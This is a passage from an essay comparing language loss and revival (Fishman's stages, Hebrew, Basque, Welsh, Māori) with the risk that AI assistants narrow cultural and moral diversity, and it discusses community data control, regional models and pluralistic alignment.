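| What to measure | If AI works like language loss | If the averaging model is right | If only delegated details converge |
|---|---|---|---|
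| Minority styles as use grows | They shrink faster and faster | They shrink, then level off | They shrink only in details people leave to the assistant |
| Habits after people stop using it | They mostly last | They drift back | People return to their own choices at once |
| Tasks with the most convergence | Those where conforming pays, such as job applications | Those where people feel most pressure to conform | Those where people care least about the details |
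| Children who grow up with it | They start with the new habits and lack the old ones | They vary as much as their parents' generation did | They vary wherever they have preferences of their own |

Researchers could already compare tasks where conforming brings a reward and people care about the details with tasks where neither is true. Writing a cover letter might be an example of the first kind, and writing a shopping list an example of the second. If shopping lists converged more than cover letters, that would suggest that people's acceptance of AI's defaults matters more than the rewards of conforming.

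The release of a much better assistant in a small language would be the best opportunity to test whether the language had been protecting local norms by keeping outside advice away. If it had, its speakers' views and family habits should move towards the assistant's usual answers, even as they use the language more. If people mainly learn their norms by taking part in village life, little should change.

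The test with children will take longer, because those who were six when ChatGPT came out won't turn eighteen until around 2034. Researchers could then ask them to write about and discuss moral problems without an assistant, and compare their answers with essays and surveys from eighteen-year-olds before 2022. If the newer answers varied much less, and those from the heaviest users of assistants varied least, that would be the first good evidence of a break like the one between Mateo and Lucía.

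## What has reversed language loss, and what could protect diversity from AI?

Several communities have slowed or reversed the decline of their language, but most have found it much easier to teach people the language than to get families to speak it. Only Hebrew has gone from having no native speakers to being the everyday language of a whole society. Many of the measures proposed for AI have a similar weakness. They would make AI better at working with small languages or unfamiliar moral outlooks, but hardly anyone has checked whether that would change how people speak or live.

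### Fishman's case for starting at home

Joshua Fishman, the American linguist whose scale EGIDS extends, set out his theory in *Reversing Language Shift* (1991). *Planning for the Survival of Linguistic Diversity* (Romaine 2006) lists its eight stages. At stage 8, only a few isolated people remember the language, and others have to piece it together from them. At stage 7, older people past the age of having children use it with each other. At stage 6, parents and neighbours speak it to children. Stage 5 adds reading and writing in the community, and stage 4 adds compulsory schooling. St 3 brings the language into workplaces outside the community, stage 2 into local government and the media, and stage 1 into universities and national institutions.

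Fishman advised communities to work from stage 8 towards stage 1 and to secure stage 6 before putting much effort into the rest. *Language revitalization at home* (2009) quotes him as saying that otherwise they would be doing little more than "biding time". He gave his reasons in a 1995 speech, *Maintaining Languages*. Children learn a mother tongue in infancy from people they are close to, while school pupils follow a programme and then leave. Someone who learns a language at school has to keep using it for perhaps twenty years before she has a child to pass it on to. If she uses another language with friends, in shops and at work during that time, she will probably speak that one to her baby.

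The early stages also take more effort than money, so a community can begin without waiting for the government. Mexico's 2003 law deals mostly with stages 4 to 1, while the loss rate measures what happens at stage 6.

Romaine doubts that a language must be secured in the home before expanding into public life, since she finds hardly any movement that succeeded in that order, even among larger languages. Fishman also wanted each language to have its own protected domains, but his critics object that such divisions usually reflect one group's power over another. In Australia, some linguists argued that Aboriginal people needed their languages in government offices as well as at home. That seems right about parents' motives, since parents have less reason to teach a child a language that can't be used in any office.

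When Fishman returned to a dozen of his cases ten years later, he found no "dramatic successes". The most instructive case was Yiddish in New York, which had grown stronger among ultra-Orthodox Jews and weaker among secular ones. The ultra-Orthodox keep their children apart from much of the surrounding culture, and many of their communities restrict smartphones. These barriers protect their language and norms, and would probably also limit the influence of AI assistants. Few other groups would accept such limits on their members' education and freedom.

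### Hebrew

For well over a thousand years, Jews prayed and wrote in Hebrew while their children grew up speaking other languages. In 1881 Eliezer Ben-Yehuda moved to Jerusalem, where he raised his son to speak only Hebrew. Few families copied him at first. Schools in the new Jewish farming settlements had more effect, because their pupils married each other and spoke Hebrew to their own children. By about 1916, some 40% of the Jews in Palestine gave Hebrew as their first or everyday language. Roughly nine million people speak it now, about five million of them as a first language.

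Hebrew's revival doesn't fit Fishman's order, because many people could read Hebrew long before families spoke it at home, and schools helped to create the first generation of Hebrew-speaking parents. Fishman's own explanation was that the Hebrew speakers had broken away from their old society and built a new one. They also needed a common language, because they came from places where Jews spoke Yiddish, Ladino, Russian or Arabic, whereas Mixtec speakers in a Spanish-speaking town can already use Spanish.

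The revival of Hebrew, the best-known revival of a language, also reduced linguistic diversity. Hebrew activists harassed people who spoke Yiddish in public, and later immigrants' children mostly gave up their parents' languages.

### Basque

Under Franco's dictatorship, which ended in 1975, parents and teachers ran Basque schools with little or no official support. After Basque became an official language in Spain's Basque Autonomous Community, the regional government paid teachers to study it full-time. Most families now choose schools that teach mainly in Basque. In the official language survey, the share of 16- to 24-year-olds there who speak Basque rose from about a quarter in 1991 to about three quarters in 2021.

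People use Basque far less than those figures suggest. Every few years, the research group Soziolinguistika Klusterra sends observers to listen to street conversations across the whole Basque Country, including the parts in Navarre and France. They heard Basque in 10.8% of conversations in 1989, 13.7% in 2006 and 12.6% in 2021. Romaine cites an earlier comparison by Fishman, in which Basque declined in the home between 1957 and 1987 but gained a little in schools and government.

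### Welsh

Welsh parents opened the first Welsh-medium primary school in 1939, and campaigners won a Welsh television channel, S4C, in 1982. S4C alone costs roughly £90 million a year, or about £165 for each Welsh speaker in the 2021 census. The main programme of INALI, Mexico's Indigenous languages institute, spent about 35 pence per speaker in 2024, although Mexico pays for bilingual schools separately.

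The decline has slowed since the 1980s, but the 2021 census share of Welsh speakers, 17.8%, was the lowest ever, according to Warburton (2026) in *Welsh language policy should focus on Y Fro Gymraeg*. The Welsh Government's *Welsh language data from the Annual Population Survey* gives a much higher number of speakers, estimating 843,700 in the year to March 2026, against 538,300 in the census. *Number of Welsh speakers in Wales falls for the second year* (Price, 2026) reports that the survey's estimate rose from 731,000 in 2010 to 896,300 in 2023 and has since fallen. The survey's interview method has changed and its official accreditation is suspended, so small rises or falls in its estimates mean little.

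Diari de la Llengua's *Cau el percentatge de nens que saben gal·lès* (2026) reports that the share of children aged 3 to 15 who can speak Welsh fell from 59% in March 2019 to 48% in June 2026. The survey's problems are unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the census also recorded a fall among schoolchildren between 2011 and 2021.

The previous Welsh government aimed to have a million Welsh speakers by 2050, as measured by the census, and to double daily use of the language, according to the BBC's *Number of Welsh-speakers lowest in eight years*. A new draft strategy keeps the million-speaker target and would have half of Year 1 pupils (aged five or six) in Welsh-medium schools by 2050, as Nation.Cymru's *Half of Year 1 pupils could be taught in Welsh by 2050* (2026) reports. Campaigners quoted in Price's *Anger as MS shares plan to 'break manifesto promise'* (2026) say the governing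 party had promised this for all pupils. The strategy, put out for consultation on 1 December in the Welsh Government's *Miliwn a Mwy*, also promises more places to use Welsh in everyday life.

### Māori

In 1982 Māori elders and parents opened the first *kōhanga reo*, or "language nest". In these preschools, fluent older people spoke only Māori to children whose parents often could not speak it. This fit Fishman's view that speakers' grandchildren can be easier to win over than their children, because the grandchildren don't feel guilty about having dropped the language. Māori became an official language in 1987, and by 1993 more than 14,000 children attended *kōhanga reo*.

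The 2023 census counted 213,849 speakers of te reo Māori, the highest number yet, according to the Māori Language Commission's *State of Te Reo Māori Report 2025* (2025). Among Māori, the number of speakers rose from 130,485 in 2001 to 182,001 in 2023, but the Māori population grew faster, so the share who could hold an everyday conversation fell from 24.8% to 20.5%. In Mexico, too, the number of speakers rose while their share of the population fell. But Mexico's speakers are older than other Mexicans, while 49% of the Māori speakers who belong to an *iwi*, or tribe, are under 30, according to RNZ's *Concern over low percentage of Māori speaking te reo* (2024).

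The revival of the Māori language began in preschools, but centres that teach in Māori fell from 7.0% of New Zealand's preschool enrolments in 2002 to 4.9% in 2023. The share of primary pupils who learn in Māori has risen to 4.1%, but only 1.7% of secondary pupils do. Māori was the main language at home for 2.6% of Māori people in 2013 and 1.8% in 2018.

Families also bear some of the cost. *The whānau taking out loans and sleeping in cars* (Johnsen, 2026) describes what some go through to attend intensive courses. In September 2026 the government renewed its language strategy (Waenga, 2026, *Tama Potaka*), and the Green Party campaigned on an extra $50 million a year (Tukaki, 2026, *Greens promise $50 million a year for te reo Māori*).

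### Speaking a language and using it

| Language and population | Can speak it | Use it |
|---|---|---|
| Basque, whole Basque Country | 30.6% of people aged 16 and over (2021) | 12.6% of street conversations (2021) |
| Welsh, Wales | 17.8% (2021) | about 10% speak it daily (2019–20) |
| Māori, people of Māori ethnicity | 20.5% (2023) | 10.8% speak it to children at home at least as much as English (2023) |

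The measures of use differ, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. One person who can't follow the small language, like the daughter-in-law who knows only Spanish, can make a whole group switch, so the gap in each row doesn't have to mean that speakers are disloyal. If a share *p* of people speak the small language and *n* people meet at random, the chance that all of them speak it is *p*ⁿ. When 30% speak it, the chance is 9% for a pair and less than 1% for a group of four.

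It therefore matters where the speakers live. Suppose two towns of equal size each have 30% Welsh speakers. In both, 9% of random pairs of residents could talk in Welsh. If one town had 60% and the other none, the figures would be 36% and zero, an average of 18%. The same number of speakers would have twice the chances to use Welsh. This supports Warburton's argument that policy should put the Welsh-speaking heartlands first. It also means Wales could reach a million Welsh speakers without people speaking much more Welsh, if those speakers were scattered among English speakers.

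New Zealand's forecasts show a similar gap. The country aims for a million people to be able to talk about basic things in Māori by 2040, and a forecasting model predicts it will come close. It also aims for 150,000 Māori aged 15 and over to use the language as much as English by then, but the model predicts fewer than 69,000. The model has no direct data on use, so the second forecast counts fluent speakers who live where at least 30% of people are fluent.

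An AI assistant that spoke good Welsh would never force a user to switch to English, but it would do nothing for the group of four unless it helped the fourth person learn Welsh.

### Putting a language on the list

Adding a language to a product is the easiest measure for a company and the one most like symbolic recognition. In June 2024 Google Translate added 110 languages, including Yucatec Maya, Zapotec and one form of Nahuatl. It lists Zapotec as a single entry, although Zapotec has many variants.

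Nominal support for a language can also hide basic errors. OpenAI's researchers thought they had trained Whisper, their speech recogniser, on 9,000 hours of Welsh audio with English translations. When Whisper translated Welsh badly, they checked the recordings and found that most were English audio that software had mislabelled as Welsh.

Recognition can still help, because a teenager who finds Maya listed beside French and Japanese may feel less ashamed of it. Instituto Nacional de Lenguas Indígenas' *Plan de Acción de México* (2022), Mexico's plan for the United Nations decade of Indigenous languages, attributes the failure to pass on Indigenous languages more to discrimination than to the need for Spanish. But the effect on shame is a guess, and it would wear off quickly if the translations were poor.

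Some supporters of small languages oppose adapting them to every modern activity. Romaine cites Richard Benton, who argued in 1999 that doing this for Māori would spend scarce resources on marginal uses. "Let English remain the language for Geekdom", he wrote. His argument was stronger when computers were for specialists. If people now ask AI assistants about school, illness and family quarrels, using only English with them would keep Māori out of everyday conversations as well as scientific ones.

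### Speech tools and data in New Zealand

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, had decades of recordings of native speakers and wanted to make them searchable. In 2018 it asked the public to read sentences aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku used the new recordings to build its own speech recogniser. By 2024 it reported 92% accuracy in Māori and 82% when speakers mixed Māori with English. It has also made an app that helps learners with pronunciation.

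This comes closer to transmission than any of the other measures, because it lets learners hear how fluent elders really talked. Fishman described a young man trying to learn a language who could find only slow, careful lesson recordings and no animated conversation. But Te Hiku's accuracy figures don't show whether any family speaks more Māori at home. The survey that asks Māori about this in most detail is next due in 2028.

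Te Hiku also kept control of the recordings. It shares them under a licence, based on *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship), that requires users to ask permission and return benefits to Māori. In a September 2026 lecture reported by INAH, Manuel Mager made a similar case for Mexico, arguing that communities should help design the tools as well as supply the data. Community control could also catch errors that outsiders miss, as Chang expects. Any Welsh speaker, for example, would have noticed the mislabelled Welsh within seconds.

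A licence can protect only what a community has not already published. Te Hiku complained in 2023 that OpenAI had trained Whisper on more than 1,300 hours of Māori speech from the web without asking. Smaller peoples also lack an archive and staff like Te Hiku's. Mexico's new research network could supply some of the expertise they need. It had 1,691 members by April 2026, and 189 of the 259 in its southern branch speak an Indigenous language, according to Secihti (2026).

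### Regional and personalised models

Latam-GPT, led by Chile's national AI centre, is a language model for Latin America. Institutions across the region supplied documents, and the centre released a first version early in 2026. News reports put its starting budget at about $550,000, far less than the largest companies spend. It should handle Latin American history, law and ways of speaking better than a model trained mostly on English.

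But its training text is overwhelmingly Spanish and Portuguese, and Indigenous languages have mostly been left for later. If the model succeeds, it will help Mexican Spanish compete with English, but it will also make Spanish more useful compared with Mixtec. Nahuatl had a similar position in New Spain. Tomás may find advice that sounds like Mexico City easier to accept than advice that sounds like California, though it may be no closer to what his village expects.

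Many regional models are also less independent than they look. Recent versions of SEA-LION, a Singaporean family of models for South-East Asia, build on models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Further training can teach such a model new facts and phrases but leave many of its original defaults unchanged.

A personalised assistant can preserve the habits a user already has, but it can't supply ones the user never had. Fishman described groups of old people who joke, argue and sing in their language but have no younger speakers to succeed them. An assistant that suited Juana perfectly would help her as such a group helps its members. An assistant personalised to Lucía, who answers her grandmother in Spanish, would learn to use Spanish.

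### Training models on several moral outlooks

Researchers call attempts to make a model reflect many people's values instead of one set "pluralistic alignment." Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three versions in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). Suppose Tomás asks whether he owes his parents part of his wages. An "Overton" pluralistic model lays out the range of reasonable answers. A steerable model argues from a particular outlook if he asks it to. A distributional model varies its answer from one user to the next, giving each answer as often as a chosen population would.

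The first version widens what Tomás knows, but everyone who asks gets the same list. The second works only if he thinks to ask, and most people probably won't. The ability may go unused, like the Welsh of people who learned it at school and never speak it. Even when users do ask, models reproduce a country's outlook only partly, as Wedgwood and colleagues found.

The distributional version has a less obvious flaw, which is that it can erase differences between communities while preserving overall variety. Suppose 80% of people in one town think grown children owe their parents support, and 20% do in another town of the same size. A model matched to the combined population would answer yes half the time in both towns. If everyone adopted the answer they got, overall opinion would still be evenly split, but the towns would no longer differ. To avoid this, the model would have to match each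 community separately, which requires knowing what people there think and which community each user belongs to.

Training data are a further obstacle. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 models. Companies often train a model by having people choose between its draft answers, but if all the drafts reflect similar preferences, the company can't learn from those choices that someone wanted something else. Prompting the model for different drafts helped considerably. This method makes better models possible, but the finding doesn't show that their users would stay more varied.

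Someone also has to decide which outlooks count as reasonable. For example, a model that followed local custom in Santa María Quiegolani in 2007 might have produced the answer, for Eufrosina Cruz, that a woman could not be mayor.

An assistant could come closer to real transmission by encouraging people to ask each other for advice. For example, before drawing up a budget, it could suggest that Tomás talk to an uncle. Companies might worry that this would irritate people, and nobody seems to have tested whether it changes what families do.

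### Would the tools replace speakers?

Translation apps and talking tutors would remove some of the paid work and conversation that now give people a reason to keep a language. A court with a Mixtec translation app has less reason to hire an interpreter, and a child with a talking tutor has less reason to visit her grandmother. Translation would also help fewer people than one might expect, since 88% of those who spoke an Indigenous language in Mexico in 2020 said they also spoke Spanish, up from 71.7% in 1980.

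The reply is that many people have no speaker for a tool to replace. INALI has certified too few interpreters for most variants, and a Māori parent who can't afford a course may have to choose between an app and nothing. This is a good argument for tools aimed at such gaps, but a weaker one for a general-purpose companion that is always available and easier to talk to than a grandmother. Fishman mentions programmes in California that pair young learners with older speakers, and a tool that arranged such meetings would avoid the objection.

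### Can a community say no?

Some peoples don't want outsiders to profit from their language, or to have some of its words at all. In 2022 the Standing Rock Sioux council in the United States banished the non-profit Lakota Language Consortium after a dispute over its copyright in materials based on elders' recordings. Training a commercial AI model on those recordings would make them much harder to get back.

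Refusal also has a drawback, because assistants will keep working badly in the language and speakers will have more reason to switch to another. Iceland instead worked with OpenAI, and 40 volunteers helped improve GPT-4's Icelandic. But Iceland has its own state and schools, and its children already learn Icelandic at home, so it had less to fear from losing control.

Mixtec has 81 variants and its speakers have no single government, so it is also unclear who could refuse on their behalf. Chang notes that people within a community have different interests and unequal chances to take part. A licence for one purpose, such as a medical translator that runs on a clinic's own computer, may be easier to agree on than permission for every use.

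### Would a model freeze the culture?

A model trained on old texts may describe a people as they used to live. If Tomás asked about *tequio*, it might describe the rules of the 1970s, although many towns now let migrants pay someone to work in their place. Younger people could then treat the old description as correct. Romaine describes a view in Guatemala that only features from before the Conquest belong to "true" Indigenous culture, which makes anyone who lives differently seem inauthentic. The purists in the Malinche towns did similar harm without AI.

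Better records would reduce the problem. Chang wants data to be labeled with its place, period and community, so that a model can distinguish one town's custom in 1975 from another's today. Speakers would also have to keep adding to the records, since even the newest models describe national values as they were several years ago.

Fishman had considered the same objection to archives. He compared a language that survives only in recordings to a museum specimen, but thought this was better than disappearing entirely for a language with no other prospects. He also collected people's statements about their own languages, and recalled one from the Ainu of Japan, who said, "We will not go into the museum." They added that they could still have children, and that those children could still laugh in Ainu.
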